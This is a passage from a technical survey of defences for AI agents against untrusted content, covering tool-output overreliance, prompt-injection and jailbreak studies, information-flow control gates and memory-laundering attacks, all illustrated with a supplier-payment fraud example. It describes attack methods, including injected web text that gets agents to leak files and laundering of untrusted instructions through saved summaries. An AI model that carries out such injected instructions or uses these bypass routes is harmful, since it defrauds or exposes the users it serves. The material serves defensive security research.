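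Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, measured how often models believe false search results. They gave 14 models 418 factual questions and a web search tool, and rewrote the results to support a plausible wrong answer, such as naming a former German chancellor as the current one. The models repeated the wrong answer in 68% of cases on average. On questions they had answered correctly without the tool, they still switched to the wrong answer 56% of the time. In a smaller test, four frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, adopted about half of the false answers.

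The experimenters then attached labels to the false results and told six of the models to take the labels into account:

| Label on the false search results | Wrong answer adopted |
|---|---|
| None | 75.4% |
| Reliability: Low | 70.3% |
| Reliability: High | 74.9% |
| Reliability: 0.10 | 71.5% |
| Reliability: 0.95 | 73.7% |
| Source: Reuters | 72.2% |
| Source: X | 71.1% |

All six models adopted the false answer less often when the result was marked "Low" than when it was marked "High", but the difference averaged less than five percentage points. With the "Low" label, they still adopted the false answer 70% of the time. Instructing the models to check conflicting results with further tool calls had about the same effect (70.0% adoption) and did not lower accuracy when the results were correct. The most successful fine-tuning method, which trained models to prefer answers that did not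 adopt the false result, lowered adoption by at most 4.7 points.

Labels did much better in *GraphRAG under Fire* (2025), a study of attacks on systems that build a graph from their documents. The experimenters added a sentence to each passage that rated its trustworthiness 3 out of 5 if the source was questionable and 5 out of 5 if it was clean. On a set of questions that require combining several facts, the attack success rate fell from 89.2% to 45.7%. The sentence was added before indexing, so it could also have influenced the graph's descriptions, which the source filter in Yingyan He's study did not catch.

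The gap between the two experiments may exist because the planted claim in the graph study competed with a genuine passage that had a better score, whereas Yang and colleagues seem to have given every search result in a test the same label. A model that rejected the false answer in their tests could only answer from memory or search again. Labels may therefore help a model choose between two passages more than they help it reject the only one it has. The payment agent can check C against the register, which is the more favourable case, at least until it deals with a new supplier.

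The graph result is also a best case, because the experimenters already knew which sources to mark down, and almost half of the attacks still succeeded. They reported no test in which honest passages scored 3 out of 5, or in which planted text supplied its own high score.

Models can believe tool output more readily than user input, even though tool output ranks lowest in authority to give them orders. When Yang and colleagues supplied a wrong calculation as the output of a code tool, six models adopted it 40.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% when the user supplied the same output. The two set-ups also differed in other ways, such as whether the model could call the tool again.

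The answer often gives the reader no sign that something went wrong. Across the search and calculation tasks, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated a false result included a warning. Two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in their reasoning in at least 88% of the calculations where they then reported the wrong value. In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge*, poisoning cut accuracy by 21.6 points but the share of strongly assertive answers by only 4.3 points, so a confident tone was not a reliable sign of a correct answer.

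### Sources that models favour

Models do weigh sources when passages conflict. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about a fictional person, place or product. They first recorded how likely the model was to choose table A's value with no sources given, and then repeated the question with a fictional source for each table. The preference is the difference:

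preference for A's source = P(A, with sources) − P(A, without sources).

If the probability of A rises from 0.5 to 0.7 when A comes from a government agency and the other table from a social media user, the preference is 0.2. Overall, the models favoured governments over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual.

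Repetition reversed this order. When the social media user's table appeared twice under the same name, all 13 models preferred it to the government's. Attributing the two copies to different users had a similar effect, but when both names stood above a single copy, the models still preferred the government's table. They were evidently responding to the repeated text more than to the number of sources. A thief could exploit this by sending the same bank details in three emails, even if each was correctly labelled "untrusted".

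Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Fine-tuning worked better on the one small model that Schuster and colleagues trained. Combined with a prompt about credibility, it reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preference. The tests used tables and forced the model to choose an answer without reasoning first, so an agent that reasons at length may behave differently. A program could also remove exact duplicates before building the prompt, though paraphrased copies would be harder to catch.

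Models also handle stated reliability badly when it shows that a source should not be followed. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models answered four-option multiple-choice questions after reading a prediction from a source of stated accuracy. Both models moved substantially towards the predicted option even when the stated accuracy was 25%, which is no better than chance, or 0%, which means that the option is certainly wrong.

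Models also have their own preferences among real sources. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models pairs of news stories that had the same meaning but carried different outlets' names. Several models consistently preferred certain outlets, and instructions to ignore the source were largely ineffective. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, tested agents on shopping, booking and research tasks. When an item from a favoured source met one requirement fewer than an item from a disfavoured source, agents still chose it about two-thirds of the time. Adding a favoured source's name alone made agents more likely to choose an item.

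Khan and colleagues warn of impersonation, because models tend to treat similar-looking names and web addresses alike. Tagging C as "from: paper supplier" in the prompt could therefore make it more persuasive than leaving it untagged, which is a reason to mark the sender's name as a claim.

### Attackers who know the defence

Most of the attack success rates above come from fixed collections of attacks. A real attacker can study the defence and try again, so an adaptive evaluation lets the tester do the same. Ye and colleagues cite October 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues in which human testers routinely reached a 100% success rate against models with near-perfect scores on safety benchmarks.

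OpenAI's 2025 model cards report that standard attempts to obtain harmful answers succeeded at most 4% of the time on each of six models. Ye and colleagues instead used text that imitated a model's own reasoning. Without refining the text after a failure, they succeeded in 17% to 52% of attempts on the GPT-5 models and more than 80% on the others. When they hid similar text in a web page that an agent had to summarise, the agent leaked a private file in 56% to 70% of trials, whereas ordinary injections had succeeded in at most 2% of trials on every model but one. In the tests on harmful requests, rewriting the same argument in a different style cut the average success rate from 61% to 10%, so the models were reacting mainly to the text's style.

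Zhang and colleagues ran two adaptive tests on Llama 3 8B, using automated attacks with full access to the model's weights. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 50.7% and 48.4% of the time. Safety training alone reduced the rates to 3.2% and 19.7%, and safety training with rings reduced them to 1.4% and 1.6%. This is the best evidence for the rings, because they mostly removed a serious weakness that safety training alone had left. The attacks could freely change the wording of ring 3 text, but not its ring.

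In practice, an attacker would probably target how the program assigns rings. If an employee pastes the text of C into a request to the payment agent, a program that labels text by its immediate sender will put the thief's bank details in ring 2. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot influence that assignment, so neither test covers this case.

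## Carrying labels forward and blocking actions that depend on untrusted content

A model may ignore the labels in its prompt, so a safer design uses a program outside the model to allow or block actions. The program tracks what the agent has read in the current session and checks each action before it runs. Computer scientists call this information-flow control, and work on it for ordinary software goes back to the 1970s.

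### From the email to the payment

When a model writes something after reading several texts, the program outside it can't easily tell which of them influenced the result. The usual rule therefore treats all of them as influences:

label of the output = least trusted label among the inputs.

Biba's low-water mark policy applies the same minimum to a program that reads a file. Here it applies to the model's context and to everything the model writes from it. For the supplier-payment agent, the labels develop like this:

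| Step | What happens | Label of the new text | Label of the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks the agent to pay the paper supplier | Trusted | Trusted |
| 2 | The agent reads A, the finance policy | Trusted | Trusted |
| 3 | The agent reads B, the supplier register | Trusted | Trusted |
| 4 | The agent reads C, the emailed document | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| 5 | The agent proposes a payment | Untrusted, because the context is | Untrusted |

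An action gate checks the proposed payment before it reaches the bank. Its policy lists each consequential action and the trust level it requires. If payments require "trusted", the gate blocks this one or requires the user's approval. Looking up another supplier has no outside effect, so the gate allows it.

The gate stops the payment whether the agent took the account number from C or from B. If the agent had proposed the same payment at step 3, before opening C, the gate would have let it through.

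Labels can also protect secrets. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) combines the trust label with a list of people who may read the data. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, the agent may send a summary of both only to Bob and Carol. This limits what an attacker can steal even if the agent follows an injected instruction.

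### Hiding untrusted text from the planner

Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built an agent called FIDES that tries to keep its context trusted for as long as possible. It handles each tool result in four steps:

1. The tool labels its result, either as a whole or field by field. An email's sender might be trusted while its subject and body are untrusted.
2. FIDES compares each field's label with that of the context. If a field would lower the context's trust, FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the planner (the model that chooses the next step) only a name such as "#read_emails_0.body".
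3. The planner can use this name in a later tool call. FIDES replaces it with the stored text just before the call, and the text keeps its label.
4. A policy check accepts or blocks the call.

The arguments of a call keep separate labels, so the policy can set different rules for each. It might require a trusted recipient for a message but allow an untrusted body. The payment agent could take the account number from B and insert C's invoice number as the payment reference, without the planner reading C.

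Some tasks depend on what the hidden text contains. The planner can open the variable that holds the text, which lowers the label of the context, or it can send a question to a second model that has no tools. The second model's answer goes into a new variable. If the system forces that answer to be yes or no, reading it exposes the planner to only one bit of information from the untrusted text, which is too little to carry an instruction. A policy may then allow actions that a free-text answer would have blocked. Costa and colleagues did not test forced answers, because most of the benchmark's tasks did not need them.

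### Results on AgentDojo

The benchmark was AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al., 2024), which simulates an office suite, a travel service, a bank and the messaging service Slack. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or summarising messages, and a program checks whether the agent completed each one. To test security, AgentDojo hides an attacker's instruction in content the agent will read and checks whether the agent carried it out.

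The table shows the share of tasks that agents running on GPT-4o completed without an attack. The ordinary agent with checks tracks labels but doesn't hide any text:

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office suite | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

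The averages over the four environments are 84%, 42% and 50%. Without checks, the ordinary agent carried out 152 of the injected tasks. With checks, neither agent carried out any. FIDES without checks still let 21 attacks through because nothing stopped the planner from opening a variable and acting on its contents. The policy check provides the security here, and hiding the text recovers some of the lost tasks.

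Travel is an exception because its policy lets many tools run in an untrusted context, so the ordinary agent lost nothing to the checks, and because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, and its average lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that the questions to the second model add time and tokens, but they did not measure how much.

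The zero is weaker evidence than it looks. AgentDojo has no trust labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks targeted it. This meant that no attack could arrive through a trusted field. They also reviewed the scores by hand and discounted some apparent successes, including attacks that only changed the wording of a text, though such changes could still mislead a person who relies on it.

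*Ghost in the Agent* (2026), which presents a rival tracking method, reports that on the paper's own benchmark FIDES flagged 94 of 140 scenarios in which no untrusted content had reached the action. FIDES also missed 23 of 40 in which the content influenced the agent's choice of steps. These misses are partly deliberate, because FIDES tracks data passed from one step to the next but not what someone could infer from the order of the agent's actions. Costa and colleagues argue that blocking such indirect flows would be too restrictive for a useful agent.

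### A plan written before the data arrives

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, keeps untrusted content from influencing the agent's plan by having a model write the plan before the agent reads any data. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a privileged model turns the user's request into a program. A quarantined model, which has no tools, converts untrusted text into structured values, such as a client's name. The software that runs the program attaches tags called capabilities to these values, and the security policies check the tags at each tool call.

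For the supplier payment, the program might be:

account = look up the paper supplier in the register

amount = ask the quarantined model for the amount in C

pay(account, amount)

If C contains an instruction to make a second payment, nothing happens, because the program is already complete. If the program had taken the account number from C, the tag on that number would let a policy block the payment. But a request such as "do whatever the supplier's email asks" is hard to handle because the privileged model has to write the steps without seeing the email.

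Three research teams have compared CaMeL with their own systems on AgentDojo. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran it on the full benchmark, where it stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. SecureClaw itself completed 59. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed 18 of 48 banking runs (37.5%) with policy checks on, about half as many as the paper's own system. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) used the 21 Slack tasks and four recent models. CaMeL completed 13 to 17 tasks without policies and 4 to 6 with policies, so most of the loss came from the policies rather than from splitting the work between two models. Competing teams have little reason to tune CaMeL carefully, so these figures may understate its performance.

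In that comparison, CaMeL took about a third as long as Zhou and colleagues' own system, mainly because CaMeL writes one program at the start, while their system calls the model again as results come in.

### Programs that have to pass a type check

Zhou and colleagues' system, ELBA, also has the agent write programs, but lets it read one program's result before writing the next. The programs are in Haskell, a language whose types specify what kind of value a program produces and what effects it may have, such as writing a file. The compiler checks the types before anything runs and rejects a program that breaks them, so a policy can be written as a type. Any agent that the program starts works under the same restrictions or tighter ones.

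In one test, an agent compiled lists of references using a function that accepted only "trusted" entries. The agent could obtain these only by fetching them from DBLP, a computer science database. None of ELBA's 925 references was wrong, while an ordinary agent with web search got 19 of 1,002 wrong. A company could protect payments in the same way, with a "verified account" type that only the register lookup can create. A program that tried to pay an account number copied from C would not compile.

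ELBA controls information flow with an existing Haskell library and a low-water mark policy, so an agent that reads a web page drops to the privileges of the page's source. ELBA completed 8 to 10 of the 21 Slack tasks with policies on and 14 to 18 without them.

No AgentDojo attack succeeded against any of the four models in the Slack tests, even with the policies off, so a new defence could appear to stop these attacks without doing anything. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated a compromised model. Whenever a part of the agent received data containing an attack, they replaced its whole prompt with that data, so that part carried out the attacker's instructions. Without policies, 16–42% of injections then succeeded, depending on the model. With policies, none of 2,940 succeeded, after a manual review of 29 runs that the benchmark had wrongly counted as successful attacks. The share of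 user tasks completed fell from 67–76% to 40–48%.

### One untrusted page marks the whole context

These losses are largely due to over-tainting, also called label creep, which follows from Biba's problem that a level can only fall. If each tool result has a 10% chance of being untrusted, independently of the others, the chance that the context is still trusted after n results is 0.9ⁿ, which is 35% for 10 results and 12% for 20. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Once the planner had read the file, the policy blocked the transfer the user wanted.

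Dividing the work among several agents helps, because each has its own context. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated this without language models. The simulation spread tasks of 20 tool calls over 5 to 20 agents and measured the share of calls that introduced a restrictive label or ran under one. The labels stood for secret data, but labels for untrusted data accumulate in the same way. The share fell as the number of agents grew, but it was higher when the agents communicated through a central coordinator, which picked up labels from one agent and passed them to others.

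Direct links between all agents avoid this problem, but someone has to monitor each link, and the number of links grows from 10 with 5 agents to 190 with 20. Giving the tools that introduce restrictive labels to a few dedicated agents also reduced the share. No arrangement prevented the loss completely, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a controlled way to relax labels.

### Relabelling by the inputs that mattered

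If the payment agent read C but took everything in the payment from B, a more precise rule would ignore C's label. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to detect such cases from the model's attention. An input can reach the output only through attention, but a model may attend to an input without using it, and an input that receives very little attention can still determine the answer. Sightline therefore trains a classifier on labelled examples to recognise which patterns of attention indicate that the model used an input.

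The developer chooses an acceptable miss rate, such as 1% of real influences. Sightline then uses further labelled examples to set a threshold for removing labels. On calls to language models in open-source software, with a 1% target, it removed 44% to 66% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model. Each check took 0.12 to 0.20 seconds.

The test on an AgentDojo agent was smaller and allowed a higher miss rate, with a target of 5%. Sightline removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels and missed 3.9% of real influences. A gate that used the remaining labels still blocked all 34 tool calls that carried out an attack. With so few attacks, that result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 8%.

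Relabelling weakens the guarantee. Under the strict rule, an action that depends on C always carries C's label. Sightline guarantees only that it will rarely lose the label, on average, in cases similar to those used to set the threshold, and an attacker can look for cases that differ from them. Finding which fragment influenced an action is a separate research problem, and some researchers train classifiers on graphs of the agent's steps to do it.

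### Reading untrusted text in a temporary branch

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) keeps the strict rule but gives the agent ways to continue after a block. The system can start a temporary copy of the agent, called a child branch, with the same context and label. The child reads the untrusted page, which lowers only the child's label. The original agent keeps its label if it discards the child or accepts an answer in a format fixed beforehand. The format can allow a yes or no, a number within limits or a choice from a list, but no free text. The people who configure the system must still decide whether to accept such an answer as trusted.

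A support agent could have a child read a public bug report and return only a ticket number, a severity and a component name. This resembles the yes-or-no questions in FIDES, but APPA creates the child when the agent needs it, and the child can use tools.

When the gate blocks an action, APPA also searches for permitted ways to proceed and lists them for the agent, such as completing a required earlier step or getting approval from a person or an authorised program. An approval covers one exact call and does not raise the agent's label, so permission for one payment can't be reused for a second. Before a call runs, the gate also works out how it will change the label. If a single tool reads a confidential file and emails it, a check of the current label alone could approve the email before the file had made the context confidential.

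Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three models on two benchmarks, AgentThreatBench and Bench-Corp. AgentThreatBench covers poisoned memory, hijacked agents and stolen data. Bench-Corp, which they wrote themselves, consists of 20 longer office tasks. APPA completed 64% to 77% of tasks on AgentThreatBench and 87% to 91% on Bench-Corp, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 runs. The attacks were capable of succeeding, since 30% to 40% of them did on Bench-Corp when the experimenters loosened the policies.

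APPA's recovery methods account for much of its usefulness. With one model, it completed 88% of the Bench-Corp tasks. It completed 56.5% without the child branches and 35.0% without the suggested ways to proceed, still with no successful attacks.

The comparison with FIDES is less informative because Kravchenko and colleagues wrote its policies and left out several of the benchmark's rules, such as who exactly may receive a document. With those policies, FIDES completed 36% to 46% of Bench-Corp tasks and let through 26% to 35% of attacks. They did not use AgentDojo, partly because current models already resist its attacks. The 1,320 runs repeat only 44 different tasks, so the zero is weak evidence about new kinds of task.

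Requiring approval can also fail, because people who see many requests tend to approve them without reading them. A user who approves a payment to the account in C without telephoning the supplier has not verified the account. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points to research on planning around untrusted data so that the agent needs to ask less often.

### What the guarantee covers

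Under the strict rule, the guarantee is:

a consequential action runs only if the labels of its arguments, and of the context that chose it, meet the levels that the policy requires.

The guarantee holds whatever an attacker writes and however the model responds, because neither the attacker's text nor the model's output can change a label or the policy. It depends on correct labels, a policy that covers every consequential action, and an enforcement program that nobody has tampered with. Where the policy allows approved exceptions, the guarantee is only as reliable as the person or program that approves them.

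The guarantee doesn't cover whether the content is true. The user might ask the payment agent whether the paper supplier has changed banks. The agent reads C and answers yes. FIDES doesn't treat an answer to the user as a consequential action, so no gate checks it. If the user then enters the new account number in the register by hand, the register will label it "trusted", and the next payment will pass the gate.

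Recommendations have the same weakness. If the agent compares two suppliers using web reviews and one of the suppliers wrote those reviews, the agent may recommend that supplier. If the user then places the order, the gate has still worked as designed.

A false value can also enter a permitted action. An invoice is often the only source for the amount due, so a practical policy might require the account number to come from a trusted source but accept an amount of up to £5,000 from an email. A dishonest supplier can then bill £4,900 for £900 worth of paper, and the gate will allow the payment. Reducing the loss requires a check in addition to the label, such as a limit on the amount or a comparison with the purchase order.

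Hiding the text from the planner doesn't prevent this. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that tells the second model to produce an empty summary. The planner, which never reads the email, sends the blank summary to the right person. Even an answer limited to yes or no can be false. If the payment agent asks a child branch whether C confirms the account number in B, a thief's letter can make the branch answer no. The agent may then withhold a payment that was due, and most policies would allow this because no money leaves the account.

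The gate is also only as reliable as the labels it receives. If D's label lost its link to the earlier email when the agent saved the note, the gate will treat the thief's account number as trusted.

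## How labels are lost in summaries, tool outputs and long-term memory

Note D in the supplier-payment example reads "Supplier has changed banks, new details confirmed." Suppose the agent saved this note in September, paraphrasing an email that gave new bank details and claimed the bank had confirmed them. In October the agent retrieves the note without the email, so the text looks like something the agent found out for itself. An action gate would have stopped a payment in September, while the email was still in the context, but in October the context contains only the note.

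Louck calls it laundering when text loses the mark of its untrusted origin but still affects the agent. FIDES and CaMeL track labels within one session, so on their own they don't cover a note that the agent saves in one session and reads in another.

### Summaries, echoes and false agreement

D lost its label in the simplest way, when the agent itself summarized it. Louck gives another example, in which a web page contains an instruction to send the customer list to a certain address whenever someone mentions backups. The agent saves a paraphrase of it while researching something else. Weeks later, the user asks about backups, and the agent retrieves its note and sends the list.

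A trusted tool can also repeat an attacker's text. If the agent asks the company's internal search tool for the paper supplier's bank details, the tool might find C in old correspondence and return the attacker's account number. A system that labels each result by the tool that produced it will then mark that number as trusted.

In Louck's remaining route, false agreement, the thief puts the same account number in an email, on an invoice and on a web page. A system that trusts a value when several sources agree will count these as three sources, although the thief wrote all of them.

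Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, measured how often models misstate the source of text when they write memories. They gave models material from a first task, including planted content, and asked for a helpful memory without asking them to keep track of sources. In their example, a web page's suggestion to resume a workflow becomes a note that begins "user workflow memory". On tasks derived from AgentDojo, between 96% and 100% of the memories presented outside content as the user's own history or as an established procedure.

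Memories can be laundered even when few attacks succeed. With one small model, only 8.3% of attacks succeeded in the later task, but 99% of the memories had been laundered and were still in storage. The models that wrote the memories had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, so the larger models in commercial agents may write more careful memories.

Asking the model to mention the source in its notes didn't stop the attacks. On a set of invented tasks, attacks through one small model's memories succeeded 87% of the time with ordinary notes and 97% of the time with notes that mentioned their sources. Filtering the ordinary notes for signs of an outside source left the rate at 87%, because summarizing had removed those signs.

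### Why D passes the hash check

The program computes D's hash when the agent saves the note, after the rewriting. Nobody edits D afterwards, so the hash still matches in October. Comparing it with the email's hash doesn't reveal that D came from the email, because the two texts differ. If the agent also signs its notes, the signature correctly shows that the agent wrote D.

In *MemLineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) tested a memory that relied on signatures and a Merkle tree. In a scripted attack, an agent summarised an outside document in one session and retrieved only the summary in the next. Because the signature was valid and the memory had no record of the document, the summary was treated as trusted and the agent sent the attacker's email. Signatures did stop an attack in which the planted entries came from a writer without a registered key, but an attacker can avoid that check by getting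 the agent to write the entries.

### Louck's definition and theorems

Louck argues that a defence fails whenever it bases trust on something the attacker can change. Let F be a defence that gives each memory x one of three levels, ordered untrusted < agent < trusted. Let τ be any sequence of summaries, echoes and planted copies. The defence is malleable if

F(τ(x)) > F(x)

for at least one x and one τ. It is non-malleable if F(τ(x)) ≤ F(x) for every x and τ. A system that ranks the September email as untrusted and D as the agent's own knowledge is malleable, because the summary raised the level without anyone's approval. The idea comes from work on information-flow control by Cecchetti, Myers and Arden in 2017, which Louck adapts to agent memory.

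The three theorems concern a simplified model of an agent that writes memories, retrieves them and acts. In this model, a memory from an untrusted source may cause a consequential action only if at least two independent trusted principals back it or the user has just approved that particular action.

- T1: A gate that decides from a memory's content, or from a link to its source that depends on the content, can break this condition. The counterexample has three steps: the system stores an attacker's text, the agent paraphrases it, and the agent acts on the paraphrase.
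- T2: If the system doesn't record origins when it writes memories, the condition can also fail.
- T3: A gate that decides by recorded origin, and allows only the two exceptions above, always satisfies the condition.

Louck checked these claims with TLC, a program that works through every state a model can reach. For T3, there were 3,270 states in a model with room for three memories, at most two sessions and two required confirmations. Louck also used TLC to show that no single step can break the condition from any state in which it and some basic consistency rules hold. Louck argues by hand that the result extends to any number of memories and sessions, and describes a fully mechanised proof as future work.

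The theorems also assume, as discussed earlier, that labels start out correct. They further assume that when the modelled agent paraphrases a memory, the recorded origin stays the same, though the text and the link to its source may change. T3 follows almost directly from this last assumption. It identifies which record a designer should protect, but does not show how a real program can keep the right origin attached when a model rewrites several texts into one.

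### Fixed origins and independent confirmation

Louck's system is called TMA-NM, for "Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable". It works in four steps:

1. When the agent stores a memory, the monitor records its origin and the authority that goes with it. Text from the user or a trusted tool may drive actions, the agent's own notes may only inform, and untrusted text has no authority to act.
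2. Anything derived from untrusted text inherits its distrust. D therefore becomes untrusted, whatever its wording. The monitor can't see inside most tools, so it marks a tool's result as untrusted if any of the tool's inputs were.
3. Before a consequential action, the gate looks at the value that matters most, such as the account number. If untrusted memory supplied it, the gate requires confirmation from two independent trusted principals or a fresh approval from the user.
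4. The monitor adds each decision to a hash-chained log.

Two principals count as independent only if they have separate cryptographic identities, separate administrators and no shared source of data. The monitor counts confirmations from its own records, so it does not treat three copies of the thief's number as confirmations.

As in APPA, a user's approval covers one exact action. If somebody changes the account between the approval and the payment, the approval no longer applies.

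More confirmations give more protection, but the user has to step in more often. Compromising two independent principals defeated the system in most of Louck's trials, and requiring a third confirmation brought attack success back to zero. Louck recommends two confirmations for routine, reversible actions and at least three for large payments or permission changes. A small supplier's bank details may not appear in even two independent places, in which case the user has to confirm the payment. Louck did not measure how often this would happen in practice.

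### Eight models and five defences

Louck's benchmark, MEM-INV-Bench, covers 12 fields such as finance, healthcare and travel. The agent can make payments and transfers, buy things, change settings and send data. Louck ran eight models from six companies, including Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with each of five defences:

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Confirmed legitimate actions allowed | Unconfirmed actions from untrusted text run automatically |
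|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Scoring the content | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Tracing links to sources (lineage) | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Single-session information-flow control | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The figure for laundered attacks is the average over the three routes. Content scoring stopped every direct attack, but it stopped no more laundered attacks than having no defence did. Tracing links stopped false agreement, because the links from the planted copies survived, but it missed summaries and echoes. None of the 192 attempts by each route got past TMA-NM, which is consistent with a true attack success rate of up to 2%.

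The last column covers legitimate requests whose details came from unconfirmed, untrusted text. TMA-NM asks the user about these. The systems that run them automatically are more convenient, but they would also run a thief's request without asking.

A laundered memory can look as harmless as a legitimate one, and tuning the content check did not solve this problem. In a smaller test on three models, Louck had each model rate memories for maliciousness and varied the score at which the system blocked them. The setting that allowed every legitimate action let through 25.9% of laundered attacks, and the setting that stopped every attack also stopped every legitimate action.

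Louck then removed the parts of TMA-NM one at a time. Without recorded origins, 44% of obvious attacks and 28% of disguised ones succeeded, the same as with no defence. Without the path for confirmations, attacks still failed, but task completion fell from 96% to 77%. Removing the hash-chained log changed neither attack success nor task completion. Only the origin record prevents attacks, though the log helps investigators after an incident.

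Louck also connected TMA-NM to Mem0, a production memory system that uses a language model to extract facts and rewrite what it stores. Attacks succeeded in 50% of 96 trials without the defence and in none with it, and both versions completed the same 95 of 96 legitimate actions. The labels survived because Louck's monitor kept them in its own record, outside the text that Mem0 rewrote. The trials show that the labels can survive Mem0's rewriting, but they cover only two attack scenarios, repeated across six models.

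### Baselines that lose their labels

Louck programmed all five defences, and their rules explain much of the result. The baseline for single-session information-flow control treats everything in memory as clean, so it gives exactly the same results as having no defence, and its figures of 84% and 68% were determined in advance. The baseline is fair to FIDES and CaMeL as single-session systems, but a version of FIDES that saved each note's label might well catch D.

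In the lineage baseline, a summary or an echo breaks the link to the untrusted source, and the system trusts any memory without such a link. Louck took the rule of trusting unlinked memories from MemLineage, Ouyang and Hou's system. When Louck instead required a clear link to a trusted source, the success rate for laundered summaries fell from 78% to zero. Echoes still succeeded 74% of the time because they had a real link to a trusted tool. The stricter rule also blocked every legitimate action whose source was unclear.

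MemLineage itself doesn't have to lose the link. It signs every entry and records which earlier entries were in the context when the agent wrote it. Each link from a parent p to a new entry c has a weight w(p, c) between 0 and 1, which estimates how much p influenced c. Trust runs from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), and the new entry takes the worst level among its strongly linked parents:

trust(c) = max over all parents p of [w(p, c) > t] × trust(p).

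The bracket equals 1 if the weight is above the threshold t and 0 otherwise. If t is 0.3 and the September email influenced D with a weight of 0.8, D gets level 3. If the system estimates that weight at only 0.2, D gets level 0 and the system fully trusts it. An attacker who can make the estimates too low can therefore get MemLineage to treat untrusted text as trusted.

Ouyang and Hou offer three ways to set the weights. The crudest gives a weight of 1 to everything the agent had retrieved. Another uses a second language model to estimate the influence, but an attacker could write text to manipulate that model. To make this harder, they pass the text as quoted data and limit its length. The third method uses the model's attention, which requires access to its internals.

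Repeated summaries make the estimates less reliable. Ouyang and Hou simulated a judge whose weights fell by 30% with each rewriting:

0.9, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31, 0.22.

With a threshold of 0.3, the system keeps the untrusted label through four rewrites and loses it at the fifth. The reported safe threshold for five rewrites is at most 0.10. A lower threshold also marks more harmless notes as untrusted.

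The main test of MemLineage used the crudest method, and MemLineage stopped all three types of scripted attack. This test didn't include a live model, so it shows only that the rules work as designed. In tests with live models, GPT-5.3-Codex carried out the laundered instruction in five of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage. GPT-5.4 mini did so in two of 10 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage. These tests are too small to rule out occasional failures.

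The experimenters also tried MemLineage's gate on six AgentDojo banking cases. Without a defence, the default attack succeeded in only one. When they set up the agent to trust instructions in tool output, the attack succeeded in all six without a defence and in none with MemLineage. AgentDojo has no memory between sessions, so these runs tested the gate more than the links.

With the default attack, the agent completed four of the six tasks when the gate denied suspect payments outright. In another version, the gate replaced an attacker's account number or amount with the trusted value from the bill, and the agent completed five. The experimenters took the trusted values from the benchmark's answers, but a company would need its own reliable source, such as the supplier register.

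### Knowing what a note came from

TMA-NM and MemLineage both need a record that the email contributed to D before D can inherit distrust from it. Louck's comparison does not show this shared practical problem, because its main benchmark gave TMA-NM the origin of each memory but let laundering erase the lineage baseline's links. In a real deployment, the origin and the links both have to come from observing the agent as it writes the note.

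The safest method is to treat everything in the context as a source, as MemLineage's crudest setting and the minimum rule for a single session do. But this makes the over-tainting permanent. An agent that opens one email before writing ten notes stores ten untrusted notes, and each of them taints the sessions that retrieve it. A more selective method keeps some of those notes trusted but can miss a real influence. One of the supporting studies matched text to decide which memory had supplied a value, and Louck acknowledges that an attacker could evade this by disguising the value.

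Xu and colleagues apply the minimum to each claim in a note instead of the whole note. If D contains an invoice number from the user and an account number from the email, only the account number is untrusted:

authority of a claim ≤ lowest authority among the sources that support it.

PPMF matches each argument of an action to the memories that contain it. If several match, it uses the least trusted one. This leaves more of the note usable, but the sources must still be recorded.

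They also deliberately damaged the records, which few researchers have done. When 20% of the origin records were missing, no attack succeeded, because the system treats information without a recorded origin as untrusted, but only 81% of legitimate actions went through. Wrong records were more dangerous. Attacks succeeded 8.8% of the time when 10% of user confirmations were forged, and 11.2% of the time when 10% of actions were marked as less risky than they were. A company that can't establish where an old note came from should therefore leave the origin blank instead of guessing.

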